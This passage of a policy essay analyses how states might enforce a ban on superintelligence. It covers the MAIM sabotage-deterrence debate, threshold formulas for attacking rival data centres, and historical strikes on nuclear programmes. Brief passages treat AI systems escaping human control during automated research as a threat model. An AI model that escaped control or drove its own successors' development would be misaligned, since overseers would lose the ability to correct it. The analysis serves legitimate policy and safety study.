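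Still, if nobody can say where the danger starts, fear of it does little to hold an agreement together, so governments need to set their own limit and a penalty for exceeding it. The compute limits in the draft treaty would serve as that limit. But every government would know that a training run slightly over it would probably be harmless, so only the other members' response could give a government reason to stay under it.

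The draft treaty's embargo on chip sales to outsiders would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties. It would have less force against China, which already has to manage with fewer advanced chips. Easing current export controls in return for joining might work better, much as the promise of money helped bring China into the protocol. Neither approach would have much effect on the United States, which controls most of the chip supply.

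## Mutual assured AI malfunction, or sabotage without a treaty

Trade penalties would do little to restrain the United States, but a frightened rival could still sabotage American AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that great powers would sabotage one another's projects with or without a treaty, and called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it afterwards. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

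### Two fears with the same remedy

A state without superintelligence has two reasons to fear a rival's. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may soon invent weapons that can disarm the state's nuclear forces, and could then dictate to it. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it has reason to sabotage the project without waiting to learn which would happen. A Chinese general who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could want to stop an American superintelligence as much as one who fears extinction. The theory therefore avoids the sceptics' complaint that experts disagree about extinction, because it doesn't require governments to agree about it.

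The most dangerous step would be fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of work would take a year, and America's lead of about seven months would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. Anyone who ran this process at full speed would also probably lose control of it.

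### From spying to open attack

A state would begin by spying to find out what its rival is building. The next step would be covert sabotage, which might make a model turn out worse than its developers expected. If that isn't enough, the state can move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

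Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A government planning to seek dominance through AI should therefore expect rivals to cripple its project before completion, and may decide not to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they realise it.

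Governments would still have to maintain the standoff. Each should make clear which steps it is prepared to take, so that its rival doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would make missiles less necessary, and placing data centres far from cities would make a missile strike less deadly. Governments should also keep AI chips away from reckless regimes and terrorists, whom threats might not deter. They should allow some form of inspection too, so that nobody bombs a data centre used only for ordinary services such as chatbots.

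The strangest proposal is that governments agree not to fortify their data centres. It follows the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

Rivals would have to cooperate on several of these steps. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, though the simplest need no new treaty. The stable forms therefore closely resemble arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more durable arrangement.

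### What the fear of dominance adds to the threshold

Under the earlier formula, a government that fears only catastrophe should attack if *pqL* is greater than *rW*. The dominance motive adds two quantities:

- *s*, the probability that the rival keeps control of its system and uses it to dominate the government's country
- *D*, the loss that this would bring

Leaving the project alone now has an expected loss of *pL* + *sD* instead of *pL*, so attacking is better when

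*q*(*pL* + *sD*) > *rW*

or, solving for the probability of catastrophe,

*p* > *rW*/(*qL*) − *sD*/*L*.

The first term is the old threshold for action, and the fear of dominance lowers it by *sD*/*L*. The cases below use invented numbers, with an added risk of war of 50% and a war half as bad as the catastrophe.

| Chance the attack works (*q*) | Chance the rival dominates (*s*) | Loss from dominance relative to catastrophe (*D*/*L*) | Action threshold |
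|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | – | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4 | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 105% |

A government that ignores the risk of domination would attack only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. For a government that sees an even chance of domination, and thinks domination would be 40% as bad as catastrophe, the threshold falls to 30%. The 5% threshold might suit a ruling party that regards losing power as almost as bad as extinction, although its citizens would probably disagree.

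The fear of dominance can't justify an attack that is unlikely to work. When *q* is 20%, that fear lowers the threshold from 125% to 105%, which is still above 100%, so the government shouldn't attack even if it is certain of catastrophe.

This formula also implies that a safer American superintelligence would hardly reassure a government that fears domination almost as much as death. Suppose American engineers get better at controlling their systems, and every percentage point they take off *p* is added to *s*. A shift of ten points then cuts China's expected loss by 6% of *L* if *D* is 0.4*L*, but by only 1% of *L* if *D* is 0.9*L*.

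### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

Nuclear retaliation is almost certain to devastate its target. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that sabotage is much less reliable, since the rival could rebuild or move the work. The attacker would also risk serious retaliation. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

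Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States. It could probably steal an American model, and its nuclear forces might survive whatever the model invented.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest projects are easy targets. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips in huge, hot buildings, most of the companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block their supply chains for months or years. They add that sabotage comes before the danger and can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, so it doesn't need to resemble nuclear retaliation. As for China's small lag, they argue that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

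The reply makes a good case that states can damage AI projects, but it doesn't show that the damage would be enough. David Abecassis reports in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both without stopping either. He admits that his sample is small.

Covert sabotage may also get harder as developers improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then depend entirely on threats to fire missiles, which would make it dangerously unstable. Governments would no longer have the milder options that were supposed to keep them from starting a war.

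Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its AI programme. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. If they are right, a state has little to lose by carrying on. In the deterrence formula from the section on rogue data centres, *K*, the extra loss from an attack, would be zero, and the state would stop only if it were certain that the attack would come. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten something more valuable than the programme, which would raise the risk of war.

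RAND's argument goes a little too far, because a country that stops training new models can still use its data centres for ordinary AI, which it can't do after a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that the threats would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop, because the rival might choose less risky methods and would have to divert money from research to defence. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would also learn how aggressive it was. These are real benefits, but a ban has to prevent superintelligence, not just slow it down.

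### Putting numbers on the theory

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later broke MAIM into three claims and gave each a rough probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

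Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply before Delaney wrote, and he drew on it, so it doesn't address his figures.

His estimates also imply about a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, or two dangerous failures for every three successes. The failures might not all lead to war, since the United States could repair the damage and carry on. But Delaney notes that China seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, so a conventional attack on an American data centre could look like the start of a nuclear one.

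The three claims also affect one another. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If Chinese leaders judged this well, they would attack mostly when Washington was going to yield, and dangerous failures would be rarer. The estimates are one person's guesses, but that person takes the theory seriously, and the estimates are far from implying that MAIM is the default.

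### Noticing the danger in time

A state can't sabotage a bid for dominance that it doesn't notice. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), sees four obstacles to noticing one. Counting chips and data centres may be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

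Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage the project needlessly, or might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies raise the alarm over 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. If each government suspects that the other is about to act on a false alarm, it has a reason to strike first.

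Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments follow their advice. They think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might otherwise choose outright war, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make this less likely. They are right that the danger comes from poor visibility, but a government that relies on sabotage still has to decide how to respond to each alarm.

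Abecassis thinks the alarm would come too late even if it were accurate. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line that would trigger sabotage. MIRI notes that some people think this research could produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Developers will also approach the line gradually, with AI doing a little more of the work each year, so no single step will seem to justify an attack. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues suggested that the early stages of this automation might already be visible in how much AI engineering relies on coding agents.

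The plan to get inspections by threatening sabotage also looks circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack whenever its rival crosses a line if it needs inspectors to detect the crossing. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of chips, which are easier to watch. This would prevent advanced AI altogether, but it would also delay some of the benefits of AI. It would amount to MIRI's proposed ban, enforced by threats of sabotage.

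Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden and everyone would recognise it, whereas American companies are automating AI research slowly and in the open. MIRI's argument is stronger, and Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede it when they say that inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines.

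### Making a rival less afraid

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reduce other countries' fear of dominance by convincing them that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The commitment problem makes this hard, and the next president may have different aims. A public promise binds only if the consequences of breaking it would outweigh the benefits of dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it.

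Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Delaney describes a stronger version, in which the models would also block attempts to build successors that lack that rule. It's hard to see an American president accepting this or a Chinese president trusting it.

The reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Chinese leaders would have to believe that AI can bring dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that Washington would use it against them. If they gave each claim an even chance, assuming the previous ones were true, *s* would be only 12.5%. Where the action threshold was 30%, it would then rise to 45%. Even a weak promise could therefore help if the rival already doubted the other claims.

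Other researchers would rather help states withstand the danger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, partly because they don't want to disrupt American progress. If AI projects can survive sabotage, *q* is lower and attacking them is less tempting. But MAIM depends on those projects being vulnerable, so a government can't easily pursue both MAIM and resilience.

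Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them going to war over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be more likely to attack if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. That would leave little time to act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that once one side controls such a system, the other can no longer strike back. But James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

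### Does the fear of dominance help or harm a ban?

Fear of a rival's dominance helps enforcement because it gives a state that doubts the risk of extinction a reason to act against the rival, and gives the rival a reason to negotiate. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary halt, arguing that armies want the abilities it would forbid and that states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could push reluctant states towards inspections, and then towards agreements that others can enforce.

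But a government that fears a rival's dominance will usually want dominance for itself. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how this can undermine a pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two states are level and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If the winner takes everything, the model's formula makes a joint pause stable only when each state thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the winner's advantage is 70% as large, that threshold falls to 0.8. This suggests that expecting the winner to dominate, which makes a government ready to attack a rival, also makes it less willing to stop racing. States in the model can't sabotage each other, so it doesn't show whether threats would change this.

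The same belief makes governments more reckless about safety. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of about three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10% of losing control.

Nobody else can tell which fear motivated an attack. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". They reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. In a real crisis, each government would call the other's actions coercive and its own self-defence. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in the name of a ban, Beijing would probably see an attempt to protect America's lead, and it might be right.

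The two fears can also call for opposite actions. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft makes sense for a government that fears being dominated, but it is a disaster for one that fears extinction, because two countries then have the dangerous model. In Delaney's account of how MAIM should work, the United States and China advance slowly towards superintelligence together, each still threatening to sabotage the other. This might buy time for safety research, but a ban would forbid the advance altogether.

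If a country sabotaged a rival's AI projects and also stopped its own, its motives would be easier to believe, and the rival might be less likely to fight back. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but would be more open to a slowdown that bound both countries.

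## Attacks planned and carried out against nuclear programmes

No government has yet attacked another country's AI project to prevent superintelligence. The nearest precedents are attacks on countries that were building nuclear weapons, or seemed to be. Since 1981 Israel and the United States have attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran for this reason. The United States also considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union threatened to do so in 1969, but neither went ahead.

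### American plans against the Chinese bomb

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. He expected China to be America's main opponent by the end of the decade and feared that a bomb would weaken the American position in Asia. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy found the prospect intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace what happened next.

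In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and the use of a small nuclear weapon. Another suggestion was a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called open force unrealistic. China might retaliate, and nobody could be sure that it would keep to a test ban signed under threat. This commitment problem can undermine coercion as well as agreement.

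The chiefs thought Soviet support could determine whether China surrendered quickly or the war widened. China and the Soviet Union were still formally allies but were quarrelling bitterly, so Kennedy had some reason to hope for Soviet help. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Kennedy had even considered giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that the Soviets disliked.

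Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without one shouted the loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse, since other communist governments would have been appalled to learn that he was discussing an attack on China with the Americans.

US officials then considered acting without him. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba two years earlier, and asked him whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. The Pentagon also asked for a plan for a conventional air attack. The Joint Chiefs had one by December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack instead.

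Historians disagree about how far Kennedy would have gone. Bundy claimed in 1988 that it had all been talk, which is hard to reconcile with the military plans and Bundy's own approaches to the Soviet ambassador. But there is no record that Kennedy decided to attack, and he was assassinated in November 1963.

### Why Washington let China test

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made most of the case against an attack. He argued that Kennedy had overestimated the danger. He reasoned that American forces could devastate China but China could not strike the United States, so Chinese leaders would want the bomb mainly to deter an attack. He expected some political damage, because China's neighbours might become more willing to accommodate it, but thought American promises of protection could limit that.

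In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a study of ways to attack China's nuclear programme. He thought that completely destroying the targets from the air would take too many American flights. The United States had no agents in China who could carry out an attack, and a team of 100 Taiwanese commandos could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

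He also warned that Washington might not know where all the targets were. The CIA thought Baotou had a plutonium reactor, but it was a uranium processing plant. China's first bomb used highly enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou had begun producing in January 1964, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant untouched. Three months after production began, Robert Johnson's own study described Lanzhou as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish.

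Forecasts of when China would test a bomb were no better. In February 1961 the US Air Force thought China might test one that year, as Burr and Richelson (2001) report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. In August 1964 the CIA expected no test before 1965, but China tested a bomb on 16 October.

A month earlier, on 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers had agreed that it would be better to let the test happen than to launch an unprovoked attack alone, and he had accepted their advice the same day. They kept the option of bombing the sites if a war with China began for some other reason. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action, but when Bundy asked ten days later, Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted.

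By then, better evidence would have made little difference. The CIA's director, John McCone, wanted to send a spy plane to find out when China would test. According to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the date did not matter to him. Rusk already thought the test was inevitable and could think of no political action he would take if he knew the date.

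President Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think nobody can tell how much the election mattered. They are more confident that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it didn't become the reckless power that Kennedy had feared. But American restraint may have helped lead India to build a bomb, which it tested in 1974. Robert Johnson had noted that destroying the Chinese programme would remove India's immediate reason to build one.

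China had no nuclear weapons when the United States decided not to attack it. Its size, its army and the chance of Soviet involvement were enough to make an attack look dangerous. The sceptical argument about AI is therefore slightly too narrow when it refers only to nuclear-armed states.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island that both countries claimed. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao Zedong meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but that Moscow saw it as aggression. The Soviet Union fought back, offered talks, and hinted several times that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites.

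In August 1969 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Americans had asked the Soviets much the same question in 1963. The State Department told President Nixon that Davydov's question was a curiosity and that a Soviet attack was less likely than not. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed in a note included in Burr's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (2001). He thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

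China took the threats seriously only after 27 August, when the CIA's director told reporters that Moscow was sounding out foreign governments about an attack. A few weeks later Beijing agreed to talks. Gerson calls this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to do something. But the threats probably frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow intended. They suspected the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and by mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing. On 18 October China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert.

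Moscow had asked China only to discuss a border, and China kept its nuclear weapons and went on building more. A government that threatened China over superintelligence would be asking it to give up something it might value far more than what it gave up by agreeing to talks.

It is still unclear whether the Soviet leaders ever intended to attack. American analysts thought the Soviets had good reasons not to, because a strike could not permanently remove China as a military threat. To deter an attack, China's leaders relied mainly on the prospect of a long war against an enormous army, because their nuclear force was too primitive. According to a Pakistani official who had met him, Premier Zhou Enlai said that China would answer a Soviet attack with a war that would "know no boundaries".

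Moscow also failed to get American support. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, thought a limited war between the two communist powers might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. But outside experts advised the State Department to avoid any appearance of siding with Moscow, and Nixon used the crisis to improve relations with Beijing. In both 1963 and 1969, one superpower asked the other for help against China's nuclear programme, and the other saw more to gain by refusing.

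That is discouraging for anyone who hopes great powers will enforce an AI ban together. But it may not be decisive, because Khrushchev and Nixon did not think a Chinese bomb would kill their own people. A government that thought this about a rival's AI would have much more reason to cooperate.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said it had completely reliable evidence that Iraq meant to make atomic bombs there and use them against Israel. The risk of retaliation was low because Iraq shared no border with Israel and was already fighting a large war with Iran. The UN Security Council condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions.

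People still argue about how much time Israel gained by bombing the Osirak reactor. Defenders of the raid say that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq trying. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid. The raid triggered a secret one and forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

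Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Iraq's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, calls this kind of result the preventive war paradox, in which a successful military operation leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. The Gulf War of 1991, which Saddam had brought on by invading Kuwait, stopped him.

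The raid's defenders could still be right if Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway, which is plausible given his ambition and ruthlessness. But little of the Iraqi evidence suggests that the raid by itself kept him from getting a bomb. The threshold formula for attacking a data centre included only two bad outcomes, failure and war. Judging by Osirak, an attack can also make the original danger more likely.

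Israel's attack on Syria went much better. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that it had identified as a reactor, built in secret with North Korean help. It had first asked the United States to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. President Bush refused to attack on that basis, but Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, ordered the attack on nearly the same evidence.

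Syria could have fired missiles at Israeli cities, so Israel said nothing in public about the raid for more than ten years. That let President Bashar al-Assad avoid admitting what he had lost, and he didn't retaliate. Syria cleared the site, and no evidence has emerged that it built another reactor. A civil war began in Syria in 2011, so it's hard to know how much of the delay to its nuclear programme was due to the bombing.

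An AI project would be hard to attack so quietly. A government might deny that a small secret cluster had existed, but millions of people would notice if a large commercial data centre stopped working, and the government would face much stronger pressure to retaliate.

### Iraq in 2003 and the problem of proof

Of these attacks, the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved the most confident claims and the worst mistake. Vice-President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. That October, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's analysts dissented. American officials worried about chemical weapons but expected to defeat the Iraqi army quickly, as they had in 1991.

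After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, so there was no programme for the war to delay. The war killed nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer an explanation in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that doesn't require anyone to be stupid or dishonest. In their model, a weaker state secretly decides whether to build a weapon. If it does, its rival's spies may or may not find proof. The rival then decides whether to attack.

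If spies always find proof of a nuclear weapons programme, there is no war. The weaker state knows that building weapons would bring an attack, so it doesn't build them, and its rival has no reason to attack. But when a programme can stay hidden, the weaker state may hope to finish before anyone finds out. Its rival knows this, so it may attack without proof.

Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that the bomb is worth 100 to the weaker state, an attack would do it 100 worth of damage, and the programme costs 10. The rival's spies have a 30% chance of finding proof. If the rival attacks only when it has proof, building gives the weaker state an average gain of 70 − 30 − 10, or 30, so it will build. But if the rival always attacked, the weaker state would not build, and the attacks would serve no purpose. In the stable outcome, the weaker state sometimes builds and the rival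 sometimes attacks without proof.

Suppose an attack always works and harms the rival a fifth as much as letting the other state get the bomb would. The rival is then willing to attack without proof if it sees at least a 20% chance that the other state has a programme. In the stable outcome its suspicion is exactly 20%, so four out of five attacks without proof hit a country that isn't building a bomb. If war becomes half as harmful to the attacker, the figure rises to nine out of ten. In their full model, Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit an innocent state.

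Better detection solves the problem, even if it isn't perfect. With these numbers, building stops being worthwhile once the spies have a 45% chance of finding proof, because the possible gain then no longer exceeds the expected losses. Inspectors might therefore deter cheating on an AI ban even if they would catch fewer than half of all cheats.

But the threat to attack has to be credible once there is proof. If the rival would be worse off attacking than living with the weapon, proof won't lead it to attack. China's rivals were in that position in 1964, and the rival of either great power would probably be in it too if that power openly broke an AI ban. Inspections would then deter violations only if proof led to some other penalty, such as the end of the ban for everyone.

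### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Little further enrichment was needed to reach the 90% normally used in bombs, and the stockpile would then have been enough for around ten. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a weapon within a year and perhaps within months. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Both claims could be true, because a country can be able to build a bomb quickly without having decided to.

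Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June and dropped its largest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran was less able to retaliate than it had been for years, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and killed around 30 people. It also fired at an American base in Qatar, but gave enough warning that nobody died. The fighting ended after 12 days.

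Estimates of the delay differed widely. President Trump said the bombing had obliterated the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

Iran then suspended cooperation with Grossi's inspectors, so they could no longer check what had happened to the enriched uranium. The attack destroyed a lot of equipment but also left other countries knowing less about what remained. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that air strikes may halt a programme for a while, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

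On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, giving the nuclear programme as one of several reasons. This much larger war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised world oil prices. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. After a second war, it is hard to call the first campaign a lasting solution, and Iran's response shows that a state that retaliates cautiously once may not be as cautious the next time.

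China objected to the attacks. *China warns against attacks on nuclear facilities amid Iran tensions* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that a senior Chinese official at a United Nations conference in April urged all sides to show restraint and respect international law. That position would make it awkward for China to endorse air strikes on data centres, though it might change its mind if it felt threatened.

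The 2026 war also damaged data centres. In early March, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage interrupted cloud services for banks and other businesses. These attacks were part of Iran's retaliation and were not meant to prevent superintelligence, but they showed that a fairly cheap drone can disable part of an ordinary data centre, whereas the United States needed bombs weighing over 13 tonnes to attack Fordow. Attacking an AI project may therefore be easier than preventing its owner from rebuilding it.

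### What decided these cases

Attacks on nuclear programmes are uncommon, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so general rules about them have to be tentative. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. All three conditions indicate how threatening a bomb would be in that country's hands.

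Because the study counts plans as well as attacks, its result mainly explains why governments start considering an attack. China in 1963 fits the result well, since American and Chinese soldiers had fought in Korea ten years earlier. The result explains less about why Begin carried out his plans and Kennedy did not. Comparing the cases directly helps explain that difference.

| Case | How likely was the bomb? | Could the target hit back hard? | Attacked? |
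|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Test close and almost certain | Yes, against Taiwan and American bases | No |
| China, 1969 | Already had one | Yes, with a huge army and a few nuclear weapons | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel claimed certainty, but Iraq had no weapons programme | Barely | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | US leaders claimed certainty, but the programme had ended | Only against invading troops and nearby countries | Yes |
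| Syria, 2007 | Reactor certain, weapons programme less so | Somewhat, with missiles | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 | Close to being able to build one, no known decision to do so | Somewhat, with missiles | Yes |

A target's ability to retaliate explains which programmes were attacked much better than how likely the programme was to exist. The two programmes that escaped attack were the two whose existence was least in doubt, and China would have been the first target if attackers had chosen by likelihood. North Korea also fits this explanation. In 1994 the United States drew up plans to bomb its main nuclear site but feared a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea. North Korea was poor and probably had at most one or two bombs, but it had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul.

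Some leaders did consider how likely it was that a target had a weapons programme. Bush would not bomb Syria without stronger evidence of one, even though Syria was weak. Olmert was willing to act on the existing evidence, probably because a Syrian bomb would have been far more dangerous to Israel than to the United States. So some governments seem to have accepted weaker evidence when the potential harm was more severe.

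The 1964 case is also hard to interpret because American officials became less afraid of a Chinese bomb at about the same time as they learned how difficult it would be to stop. Robert Johnson's arguments were good, and events proved him largely right. But a government with no attractive way to remove a danger also has a reason to decide that it can live with it. The same could easily happen with AI. If the only way to stop a rival was to risk nuclear war, many officials would find the experts who put the risk of extinction at 1% more persuasive than the ones who put it at 20%.

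These cases support a stronger claim than the sceptics made, because the United States did not attack in 1964 even though it was nearly sure that China was about to get the bomb. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that the United States feared something much less serious than extinction.

### Why AI may be different

A country's nuclear bomb threatens its enemies, but a superintelligence that nobody controls would also threaten the people who built it. An American president could therefore try to persuade China's president that a Chinese superintelligence would destroy China. If that argument succeeded, the United States would have no need to attack. Kennedy could not have persuaded Mao in the same way, because a Chinese bomb would not have destroyed China. Nuclear history has no close equivalent, so it may make a negotiated ban look harder than it is.

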